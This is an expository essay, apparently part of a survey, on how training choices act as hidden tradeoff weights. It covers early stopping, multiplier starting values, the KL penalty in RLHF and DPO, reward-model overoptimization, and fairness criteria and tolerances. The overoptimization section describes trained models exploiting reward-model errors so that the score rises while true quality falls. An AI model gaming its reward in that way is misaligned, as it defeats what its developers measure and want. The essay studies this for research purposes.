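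Adding more settings doesn't remove the problem. In the earlier version of the example with a second setting for carelessness, MGDA removes the carelessness but leaves any x between 0 and 1 unchanged. The convergence proof that Li and colleagues cite for MGDA holds for every starting point, so it gives no reason to prefer one of the resulting systems over another.

One can defend MGDA as a unanimity rule, under which no objective gets worse. That makes sense if the starting system has a reasonable balance. But a unanimity rule in a committee protects the existing arrangement whether or not it is fair, and MGDA likewise protects whatever balance a language model picked up from its training text and earlier fine-tuning.

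### Stopping as a weight

The result of minimizing a weighted sum depends less on where training starts. In a convex problem, the sum has a single best value, and a long enough run reaches it from any start, but a short run may not. With equal weights, the caution example minimizes 0.5x² + 0.5(1 − x)², which has slope 2x − 1. Each step subtracts the step size times this slope from x. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at x = 0, the first three steps take x to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244. A developer who stops there gets the caution level that is optimal for a weight of about 0.76 on lost helpfulness, although the weight in her code is 0.5.

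| Steps taken | x from a start at 0 | Implied weight on A | x from a start at 1 | Implied weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Stopping early has the same effect here as penalizing distance from the start. Suppose the developer begins at x = 0, adds a penalty of cx² to the total and trains to the end. The slope is 2x − 1 + 2cx, which is zero at x = 1/(2 + 2c). A penalty with c = 1.05 also gives x = 0.244. Someone who sees only the finished system can't tell whether the developer used a penalty or stopped early.

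### The first value of a Lagrange multiplier

Xu and colleagues give sensitivity to the multiplier's starting value as one reason to avoid multipliers. In theory the starting value shouldn't matter much, since the multiplier keeps changing until the cost settles at its limit, but this can take longer than the training run.

In the caution example, a limit of 0.25 on risk requires a multiplier of 1. Suppose each update changes the multiplier by 0.1 times the difference between the risk and the limit, and the system then moves to the best caution level x for the new multiplier. A multiplier that starts at 0 needs 14 updates to get above 0.5. One that starts at 10 needs about 370 to come down to 2, because it has further to go and moves slowly: the risk can never be more than 0.25 below the limit, so each update lowers the multiplier by at most 0.025. If training ends after 200 updates, the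 multiplier that started at 10 is still about 5.3 and x is about 0.84, although an x of 0.5 would have met the limit.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) used the starting multiplier to control how cautious the algorithm was. Their tasks included turning a pen in a simulated hand without dropping it and making a four-legged robot run without falling. Raising the starting multiplier led to fewer failures during training but worse final performance. For an algorithm that enforces its cost limit directly at each step, they adjusted the limit instead and found the same pattern. The starting multiplier can therefore set the tradeoff between safety and performance, as a threshold does, even though it looks like a technical setting.

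The proposed explanation is that early experience has a lasting influence. In a small grid world, an agent had to cross an island without entering the water. After heavy penalties early in training, it rated every square as dangerous and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. An agent in this state won't discover a safe route to the goal, even if the penalty later falls.

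Mani and colleagues' remedy gives the robot a learned estimate of how many steps away a failure is. When they added this to an existing algorithm on a driving task, the success rate rose from about 9% to 47%, while the total penalty for collisions during training fell from 2,715 to 1,997. That is an improvement however one weighs performance against safety. A developer still has to decide how cautious the early training should be.

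### What the reference model preserves

In RLHF, the starting point also appears in the formula, which penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the reference model is usually the one reinforcement learning starts from, which developers have already trained on examples of good answers. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

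For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, let π_ref(y) be the same probability for the reference model, and let r(y) be the reward. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's answers. Training therefore maximizes the average of

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), this is the same as

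−β ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. Dividing each term by Z gives a set of probabilities that add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The quantity to maximize is now β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Training can't change Z, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when π and π* are identical. The best possible model is therefore π*.

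The ideal result of RLHF is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. For two answers, the odds after training are the reference odds times exp(reward difference/β). If one answer is ten times as likely as another in the reference model, the less likely answer's reward must be higher by β ln 10, or about 2.3β, for the two to be equally likely after training.

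Suppose someone asks about combining two medicines. The model can explain the interaction itself or refer the person to a pharmacist, and the reward model scores the referral one point higher. The share of referrals after ideal training depends on both β and the reference model:

| β | Referrals in reference model: 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
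| 0.2 | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The answer the reward model scores highest can remain rare when β = 1, but when β = 0.1, a one-point difference in reward outweighs almost any difference in the probabilities the reference model assigns to two answers.

Two features of the reference model stay the same at every β. If two answers have the same reward, their odds relative to each other don't change, so neither does any habit that the reward model doesn't score. And an answer with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward.

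Developers have good technical reasons to use the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, it keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. A developer may therefore choose β to guard against errors in the reward model without considering that the formula also preserves the reference model's balance between caution and candour.

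### Direct preference optimization

DPO starts from the same optimum and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

The usual preference formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues can then replace the reward with the model's own probabilities and train these directly to predict which answer people chose. This removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, which simplifies training and supports their claim that DPO avoids significant tuning.

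But β and the reference model are still in the formula, and Rafailov and colleagues' summary of the procedure lists a "desired β" among the developer's inputs. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, the trained model's odds of giving one answer over another equal the reference model's odds times the human preference odds raised to the power 1/β. A one-point difference in reward corresponds to a preference of about 73% to 27%, so the table above applies to DPO too.

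The developer also has to pick the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that wrote the answers in the dataset when they have it. Otherwise, they train one on the preferred answers alone. This second reference already leans towards what people preferred, so starting from it can produce a different balance with the same β.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object that the formula distorts people's preferences even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, and the reference model recommends apples nine times as often as oranges. With β = 1, the trained model's odds of recommending apples are 9 times 70/30, or 21 to 1, so it recommends oranges less than 5% of the time. The formula reproduces people's preferences for every possible split only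 if β is 1 and the reference model recommends both options equally often.

In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model gives almost all the probability to one answer and the minority view practically disappears. To see how likely this was, they generated pairs of answers with two open language models. The reference model often put nearly all of a pair's probability on one answer, whereas the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect differences in length are partly responsible, because a longer answer's probability is a product of more factors below 1.

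Lowering β doesn't solve this, because it reduces the reference model's influence but exaggerates the majority's preference, however narrow the majority. If 51% of people prefer one answer and the reference model is evenly split, a β of 0.01 gives that answer about 98% of the probability. With no penalty, it gets 100%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the penalty is weak, small errors in how the reward model combines people's judgments can become large changes in the model's answers.

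Xiao and colleagues' solution replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, chosen so that the optimum matches the reward model's preferences exactly. Their first version made a small model produce unnatural text, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF (lower perplexity usually means more fluent text). They then limited the matching to answers to which the reference model gives a high enough probability. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for one language model and 41% for another. It also brings back the reference model and adds a probability cutoff, though they report similar results for several cutoffs.

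Whether a model should match people's preferences in proportion may depend on the question. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know about it but shouldn't assert it half the time. Matching seems fairer than always siding with the majority when the question is about menus or music, but worse when it is about medical facts or help with violence. Unless developers use different penalties for different questions, choosing between the two penalties means deciding which kind of question matters more.

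### How far to train against a reward model

A reward model only approximates what people want. Researchers use the term "overoptimization" for what happens when training pushes too hard for a high score: the model being trained starts to exploit the reward model's errors, and the quality that the score was supposed to measure declines.

The classic measurements, now mainly of historical interest for their scale, come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, then optimized GPT-3 models against these. The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning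 followed

R = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The slope is a − b − b ln d, so the best place to stop is where ln d = a/b − 1.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. A stronger penalty made the run level off sooner, so its effect was similar to stopping early, as in the caution example. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. Where it holds, a developer who sets β to zero and stops at the right moment loses nothing, but in choosing when to stop, the developer sets the priority that β would have expressed.

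With a single gold score, stopping at its peak needs no value judgment, because further training helps nobody. Two gold scores may peak at different points. Suppose a model's true helpfulness is d(4 − d) and its true harmlessness is d(4 − 0.5d), where d is how far training has gone. Helpfulness peaks at d = 2, where helpfulness is 4 and harmlessness is 6, and harmlessness peaks at d = 4, where the scores are 0 and 8. Every stopping point between these peaks is Pareto-optimal among the stages of this run, so choosing one sets a priority between the goals.

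DPO can still overoptimize even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes how DPO and similar methods perform in comparisons judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Overoptimization weakens the promise of little tuning, since someone has to find the right β or the right time to stop.

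Recent work makes the technical part of that search easier. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a model should move given the amount of human data. In the paper's theory, the possible gain has two upper limits. One grows with the square root of the KL divergence K that the developer allows, and the other with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons M. Letting K grow faster than ln M therefore risks overoptimization, and letting it grow more slowly wastes data. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3.

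The test of the theory used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, trained on noise-free labels, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in the best achievable score, while a straight line explained 57%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the predicted curve, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

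A rule like this could replace some guesswork about β, but it applies to the average prompt. If it also holds within each topic, a topic with a hundredth as many comparisons as another can support a K about 4.6 smaller. A single β or stopping time would then suit common topics but overoptimize rare ones, which may include the languages and concerns of small groups.

*EvalStop* (2026) automatically stops a run when scores on separate evaluations show that training has gone wrong. In simulation, 98% of its alarms were correct, it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, and it cut wasted computation by 22% on workloads with a lot of RLHF. The rule can detect only problems that affect scores on the evaluations someone has chosen. If they all test mathematics, a run can continue while the model becomes less polite or less safe.

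### The stopping point and the worst-off group

The stopping point also affects how accurate a classifier is on different groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compares standard training, which minimizes the average error, with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the error on the worst-performing group. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that relies on the background does well on average but badly on those 56.

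The second dataset, CelebA, asks for the hair colour of celebrities and contains few blond men. The third, MultiNLI, asks whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. The results on test data were:

| Dataset and method | Trained to the end: average accuracy | Worst group | Stopped early: average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.8% | 6.7% |
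| Waterbirds, group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 94.7% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 82.0% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On CelebA, stopping training early lowered the worst group's accuracy from 41% to 25% under the method that minimizes average error, but raised it from 41% to 88% under group DRO, which minimizes the worst group's error. Average accuracy hardly changed in either case. Sagawa and colleagues explain that a large network can eventually fit nearly every training example. Both the average error and the worst group's error on the training data are then close to zero, so the two methods have almost the same goal. Earlier in training, the network has to make some mistakes, and the method determines which groups they affect.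 A developer who chose group DRO to protect the worst-off group and then trained to the end would have lost most of the benefit.

These experiments date from 2019 and used networks that are small by current standards. The right stopping point will differ for newer models, but the mechanism should still operate wherever a model can fit its training data almost perfectly.

### Choosing among saved versions

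Developers usually save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one that does best on held-out data. They must choose how to measure which is best, and this measure can override the one used in training.

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) give an older example in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They added the word "so" to the start of 95% of negative film reviews and 5% of positive ones, making it a misleading clue to the reviewer's opinion. They then trained a classifier with a method meant to protect groups that it can't identify in advance. The checkpoint with the lowest average error had 0% accuracy on the worst group. When they used the same training settings but chose the checkpoint by its error on the worst group, that group's accuracy was 51%. With their own rule for choosing a checkpoint, which doesn't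 need to know the groups, it was 32%. The 51% is somewhat inflated because they measured it on the same data they used to choose the checkpoint, but that can't explain most of the gap between 0% and 51%.

The effect varies between tasks. Michel and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to detect toxic posts, with groups defined by variety of English and type of post. On one dataset, using group information to choose the checkpoint and settings raised the worst group's accuracy from 20% to 34% and lowered average accuracy from 82% to 79%. On another, it changed almost nothing. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) found that the worst group's test accuracy can fluctuate widely from one pass through the training data to the next, so a developer who watches only the average may, by luck, pick a checkpoint that is good or bad for that group.

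At the end of training, CRPO picks one policy uniformly at random from all those that passed its cost check. This suits the convergence proof, which concerns the average policy in that set, but it makes an early policy as likely to be picked as a late one.

In the caution example, suppose CRPO starts at x = 1 with a limit of 0.04, a tolerance of 0.01 and a step size of 0.01. It lowers x for the first 13 rounds, and all 13 policies it checks pass, including the starting one, which refuses anything that could conceivably do harm. After that, x hovers around 0.776 and a policy passes only about once every four or five rounds. In a run of 100 rounds, the random draw therefore has about a 40% chance of returning a policy from the first 13 rounds, with a caution level from 0.78 to 1. Longer runs reduce this chance.

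A developer could instead keep the acceptable policy with the highest reward, which here would have x close to 0.776. That wastes less helpfulness, but it favours policies that look safer than they are. CRPO estimates costs from a sample, and a policy that earns a lot of reward by taking risks passes the check only when its estimated cost happens to be too low.

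## Fairness constraints: which gap, which groups and how much tolerance

A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy on its worst group has already decided to compare groups by accuracy. Many fair classification methods use a different comparison, and the developer sets a limit on a gap between groups instead of a weight on fairness. This limit implies a weight on the gap, just as a cost limit implies a weight on safety. The developer has to decide which gap to measure, between which groups, and how large it may be.

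### Three criteria

Suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups of 1,000 people. In group one, 800 would repay, and in group two, 500 would.

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay, and the same share of the people in each group who would default. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) uses demographic parity and equality of opportunity, a weaker form of equalized odds that covers only those who would repay.

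Under calibration, if the bank gives some applicants a 70% chance of repaying, then 70% of those applicants in each group should repay. For yes-or-no decisions, the nearest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in each group.

Now let the bank's classifier approve 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups:

| | Group one | Group two |
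|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved, would default | 40 | 100 |
| Share of group approved | 76% | 55% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 94.7% | 81.8% |

This classifier satisfies equalized odds and fails the other two criteria.

### Why the criteria conflict

Let p be the share of a group that would repay, T the share of repayers approved and F the share of defaulters approved. The share of the group approved is then pT + (1 − p)F. If T and F are the same in both groups, the approval rates differ by

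(p₁ − p₂)(T − F),

which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the example. The difference is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if T equals F, and a classifier with T equal to F approves repayers no more readily than defaulters.

Equalized odds also conflicts with predictive parity. Among approved applicants, the ratio of repayers to defaulters is p/(1 − p) times T/F. This ratio is 18 to 1 in group one and 4.5 to 1 in group two. Equalizing T and F can't remove the difference while p differs, unless the classifier approves no defaulters. Alexandra Chouldechova described this conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A calibrated score can't have the same average for both groups' repayers and the same average for both groups' defaulters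 unless the groups repay at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

A single classifier can satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity if both groups repay at the same rate. *OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) therefore overstates the research when it says, without conditions, that no model can perfectly achieve all three on any dataset. If the repayment rates are 52% and 50%, the classifier above misses demographic parity by only 1.4 points.

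When the rates are far apart, closing the gap leaves someone worse off. To close the 21-point gap in approvals, the bank can approve 210 more people in group two. Only 50 of the people it now refuses in that group would repay, so at least 160 of the new loans would default. Or it can refuse 210 more people in group one, at least 170 of whom would have repaid. To reach predictive parity instead, the bank would apply a stricter standard to group two, and unless it also gets better information, it will refuse more people in that group who would have repaid.

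Each criterion therefore puts somebody's interest first. Demographic parity protects a group's share of the credit, which is easier to defend if the repayment records reflect past discrimination. Equalized odds favours creditworthy applicants whom the bank might wrongly refuse. Predictive parity suits the lender, who wants an approval to carry the same risk in either group. The argument over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, was a conflict of this kind. Padh and colleagues note that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as higher risk much more often than white ones. Defenders of the score answered that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates. Both claims can be true, and more data on the same defendants wouldn't settle which matters more.

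### Which groups, and measured how

OmniFair, the system of Zhang, Chu and colleagues, makes the remaining choices explicit. The user supplies a rule for dividing people into groups, a measure to compare, and a tolerance ε, the largest difference allowed between any two groups. The system then looks for the most accurate classifier within that tolerance by giving some training examples more weight than others. This method still uses a tradeoff parameter λ, but the system finds it by search, so the user never sets it.

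The choice of groups can determine whether a gap appears at all. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications each from Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and approves 70, 30, 30 and 70 of them. It has approved half of the applicants of each sex and half of each race. Parity constraints on sex and on race would both be fully satisfied, even though the approval rate for Black women is 40 percentage points lower than for Black men. Padh and colleagues' experiments on Adult, a dataset for predicting income, use sex and a version of race with only two categories, so they don't measure any differences within a category.

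Dividing people into smaller groups makes the measured gaps between them less reliable. If two groups of 100 people each have a true approval rate of 50%, their observed rates will differ by more than 5 points about half the time by chance alone. A developer who enforces a 5-point limit on such groups will often be correcting noise. With 10,000 people in each group, a chance gap that large would almost never occur, so the same tolerance is much stricter for small minorities than for large ones.

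Researchers also change the measure when they train a network with it. A gap in approvals depends on counting decisions, and a count doesn't change smoothly as the network's parameters change, so it has no useful gradient. One common, smoother substitute compares the groups' average predicted probabilities. If a model gives everyone in group one a probability of 51% and everyone in group two 49%, the averages differ by only 2 points, but with a cutoff of 50% the model approves all of group one and nobody in group two. Padh and colleagues found that their substitute, a curve that approximates the yes-or-no step, tracked the true gap better than earlier ones. A constant controls the curve's steepness, and a steeper curve approximates the step more closely but is harder to train with.

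### Tolerances and the four-fifths rule

Nobody expects a gap of exactly zero, so the strictness of a fairness constraint depends mostly on its tolerance. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, defaults to a tolerance of 0.01. It compares each group with the whole population, so two groups of equal size can differ by 0.02 under that default. OmniFair instead compares groups with one another.

A tolerance can also be a ratio, and the two forms can disagree:

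| Approval rates | Difference | Within 5 points? | Ratio | At least 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 7% | 3 points | Yes | 0.70 | No |
| 90% and 75% | 15 points | No | 0.83 | Yes |

In the second row, the groups' refusal rates are 10% and 25%. One group is refused two and a half times as often as the other, yet the case passes the test when the ratio is computed from approvals.

The 0.8 comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a hiring requirement can be unlawful because of its effects, even if the employer meant no harm. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Four federal agencies later agreed on how to assess it in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. Under the four-fifths rule, which the Department of Labor also published, agencies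 generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

That evidence only opens an inquiry. An employer whose test falls below four-fifths can still defend it as job-related, and a smaller disparity can still count against an employer if it is statistically and practically significant. Aequitas and dalex, two open-source tools for checking models, simplify the rule by using 0.8 as the default line between fair and unfair. They use the same default for loans and medical predictions, which the guidelines never covered.

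The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to intent. The opinion accepts unequal outcomes only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and it calls the guidelines' racial categories overbroad and arbitrary. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) replied that the opinion ignores more than fifty years of settled civil rights law.

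The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission wouldn't change the 0.8 threshold in existing code. It also wouldn't repeal the statute, so private plaintiffs and states could still bring disparate-impact claims.

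### Levelling down

Suppose Model 1 is wrong about 10% of group one and 20% of group two, and Model 2 is wrong about 20% of both. Three reasonable rules give three answers:

| Rule | Model 1 | Model 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates may differ by at most 5 points | Differ by 10 | Equal | Model 2 |
| Lowest average error, groups of equal size | 15% | 20% | Model 1 |
| Lowest error for the worst group | 20% | 20% | Tie |

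The 5-point limit rules out Model 1 and allows Model 2, although Model 2 is worse for group one and no better for group two. If nothing can reduce group two's errors, the most accurate way to meet the limit is to raise group one's error rate to 15%. A developer could do this by randomly reversing one in 16 of Model 1's decisions about group one. For 1,000 people in that group, this would reverse about 62 decisions, about 56 of which had been right.

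*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods reach parity by making the better-off groups' results worse, and sometimes everyone's, and that developers rarely consider whether this is the kind of equality they want. The paper applies to machine learning what philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality, which Derek Parfit named in the 1990s.

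This happens outside computing too. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion includes an example from New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, so the firefighters who had done well lost their promotions and nobody else gained one. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

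Comparing the models by Pareto-optimality doesn't show which is better, because the result depends on which objectives are included. If the objectives are the two groups' error rates, Model 1 dominates Model 2. But if the gap between those rates is added as a third objective, both models are Pareto-optimal, because Model 2 has the smaller gap.

Defenders of parity can argue that Model 2 does help group two, because many of the things that classifiers allocate are scarce, so one group's advantage is another's loss. Suppose 100 qualified people from each group apply for 100 jobs, every error is a wrongful rejection, and the employer draws lots among those who pass. With Model 1, 90 people from group one and 80 from group two pass, and group two gets about 47 jobs on average. With Model 2, 80 from each group pass, and group two gets an average of 50. This argument is good for jobs and university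 places but poor for cancer screening, where missing a tumour in one group does nothing for the other.

They can also say that the comparison leaves out a third model that nobody has built yet. Ruling out Model 1 gives the developer a reason to collect better data on group two. That seems right where too little data causes the gap, but better data won't help if group two's outcomes are simply harder to predict. Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead require a minimum standard for every group. A rule that no group's error may exceed 15% rejects both models, and a developer can't satisfy it by harming group one, but someone still has to choose the 15% limit.

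An egalitarian may hold that equality is good in itself, so Model 2 is better in one respect even if it is worse overall. This is consistent, but she needs to say how much equality counts. Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 adds 5 points to the average error and removes a 10-point gap, so it is an improvement only if a point of gap matters more than half a point of average error. The weight she gives to the gap is a tradeoff parameter, and she needs it unless she thinks equality outweighs any loss.

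### Minimizing the worst group's error

Minimax group fairness doesn't require the user to choose a weight or a tolerance. Like group DRO, it minimizes the error of the worst-off group. Training usually gives each group a weight and raises the weight of whichever group currently has the highest error, so the algorithm sets the weights.

The rule alone can't choose between Model 1 and Model 2. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020), Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro resolve such ties by also requiring the result to be Pareto-optimal across the groups' errors. This requirement selects Model 1 and avoids this kind of levelling down.

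However, minimax gives the worst-off group absolute priority. Suppose a Model 3 has an error rate of 19% in both groups. Minimax ranks it above Model 1 because the highest error rate falls from 20% to 19%. If group one has 9,900 members and group two has 100, Model 3 makes one fewer error in group two but 891 more in group one. Minimizing average error has the opposite fault, since it would allow group two's error rate to rise to 100% if group one's fell by one percentage point.

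Minimax also relies on errors meaning the same thing in every group. Group two's error may be high because its outcomes are partly random, like those of patients with an unpredictable disease. No model can then do much better for that group, yet minimax gives no weight to avoidable errors in other groups while group two has the highest error. A developer could compare each group's error with the lowest achievable for that group, but this changes which group counts as worst off. Someone also has to choose the groups. In the bank example with four groups, the worst-off groups appear only if the developer divides people by race and sex together.

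### Several fairness goals at once

MAMO-fair, the algorithm of Padh and colleagues, treats prediction error and each fairness gap as separate objectives and combines their gradients as MGDA does. It can handle several sensitive attributes and several fairness criteria at once. In tests on four public datasets, it lost less accuracy than existing methods for making classifiers fairer. That is an advantage for someone who has already chosen the fairness criteria.

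To put the objectives on one scale, the method divides each gradient by that objective's value at the start of training. As long as every objective keeps some weight in the combination, each small step then reduces all of them by the same fraction of their starting values. Suppose the prediction loss starts at 0.69, the loss from giving every applicant even odds. A step that reduces this loss by 0.069 also reduces the fairness gap by a tenth of its starting value, which is 0.01 if the network's random starting parameters give a gap of 0.1, but only 0.001 if they give a gap of 0.01. Two runs that differ only in their random numbers can therefore put very different emphasis on fairness. A starting gap of zero would also make the formula divide by zero.

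A longer list of objectives may also make training stop sooner and closer to where it began, because each extra objective can rule out possible steps but cannot create new ones. To improve prediction, parity for sex and parity for race, a step must meet three conditions, and adding equality of opportunity for each attribute makes five.

### What tuning for accuracy leaves out

Before training, developers choose settings such as the type of model, its size and how to sample the data. They usually try many combinations and keep the most accurate one. This implicitly gives fairness a weight of zero.

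Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, trained thousands of models with different settings on the Adult data. One model was 44.8% fairer than the most accurate model and only 0.8% less accurate. Fairness varied widely among models of about the same accuracy, so selecting for accuracy alone would have meant rejecting much fairer models for a very small gain in accuracy.

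A second study dealt with a bank that uses machine learning to catch fraudulent account applications. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) counted a model as fair if legitimate applicants of different ages were equally likely to be refused. Including fairness in the hyperparameter search raised fairness by 111% on average and cut the share of fraud detected by 6%, without requiring extra training. Most people would probably accept that exchange, but the bank bears the loss by missing more fraud, while the benefit goes to honest applicants in the disadvantaged age group, fewer of whom are refused an account.

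The search itself needs a weight, α, on accuracy, with 1 − α on fairness. The 2020 paper objects to fixing α at 0.5, since this assumes that a unit of one is worth a unit of the other. In its place it offers a "parameter-free" rule:

α = 0.5 × (average fairness − average accuracy) + 0.5.

If the models tried so far average 0.85 on accuracy and 0.35 on fairness, α is 0.25, and fairness counts three times as much as accuracy. The rule pushes the search towards whichever average is lower, which makes sense only if 0.6 on one scale is in some way equivalent to 0.6 on the other. Suppose the models refuse 10% of honest applicants in one age group and 20% in another. Their fairness is 0.5 if measured as the ratio of the two rates, and 0.9 if measured as 1 minus the difference. With an average accuracy of 0.85, α is about 0.33 using the ratio and 0.53 using the difference, for the same models.

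The requirement that α stay between 0 and 1 doesn't determine the two 0.5s, although Cruz and colleagues derive them from it and call them the only feasible values. Replacing the first 0.5 with 0.25 also keeps α in range, and would give 0.375 in the first example instead of 0.25. The published rule is the one that reacts most strongly, which is a reasonable design choice.

Both papers say that the people with a stake in the model should make the final decision, and that they should see the whole range of Pareto-optimal models if nothing else settles the tradeoff. By then, α has already narrowed the range. To save computation, the search tests many combinations of settings on a little data and discards most of them, partly based on α. One typical schedule starts with 81 combinations on about 1% of the data and keeps 27, then 9, then 3, then 1, so the stakeholders never see the other 80.

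### Choosing the balance after training

Newer methods let the user change the balance between accuracy and fairness without retraining the model. *You Only Debias Once* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a network with two complete sets of parameters, one trained for accuracy and the other for accuracy plus demographic parity. During training, the algorithm repeatedly mixes the two sets in random proportions and improves the mixture. Afterwards, the user chooses the mixture by setting a number between 0 and 1.

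Training the adjustable model took 36% longer on average than training an ordinary model and used twice the memory. On an employment dataset, the table of running times lists 4.25 seconds for the adjustable model and 3.53 for one fixed model, so training 100 fixed models would take nearly six minutes. (The abstract appears to swap the two figures.) At a given level of fairness, the adjustable model was about as accurate as separately trained models, and sometimes more accurate.

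Han and colleagues' method lets users adjust a model's fairness, but only within a preset range. At the fairest setting, the model minimizes prediction loss plus A times the parity gap, with A set to 1 for simplicity. A user who chooses this setting therefore gets an equally weighted compromise between the two rather than the fairest model available. The method also fixes the fairness criterion before training, so a user who later prefers equalized odds has to retrain the model.

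*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* has the user choose a tolerance δ on the demographic parity gap instead. Its motivating example is a company whose model meets fairness guidelines until the authorities tighten them, at which point retraining would be too expensive. The method estimates each applicant's chance of a good outcome and applies a different cutoff to each group, moving the cutoffs only as far as δ requires. Its training stage arranges the data so that relaxing δ recovers as much accuracy as possible. In experiments, it consistently beat the method it builds on, which only adjusts cutoffs, and was competitive with methods that need retraining for each new balance between fairness and accuracy.

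Smaller groups get larger adjustments to their cutoffs because mistakes about them reduce overall accuracy less. If a group makes up a share p of the population, its cutoff moves away from 50% by t/(2p), where t is the penalty weight on the gap. With t = 0.05, a group that is 90% of the population faces a cutoff of about 53%, and the remaining 10% face one of 25%. The user chose only δ, and the rest follows from maximizing accuracy for the whole population.

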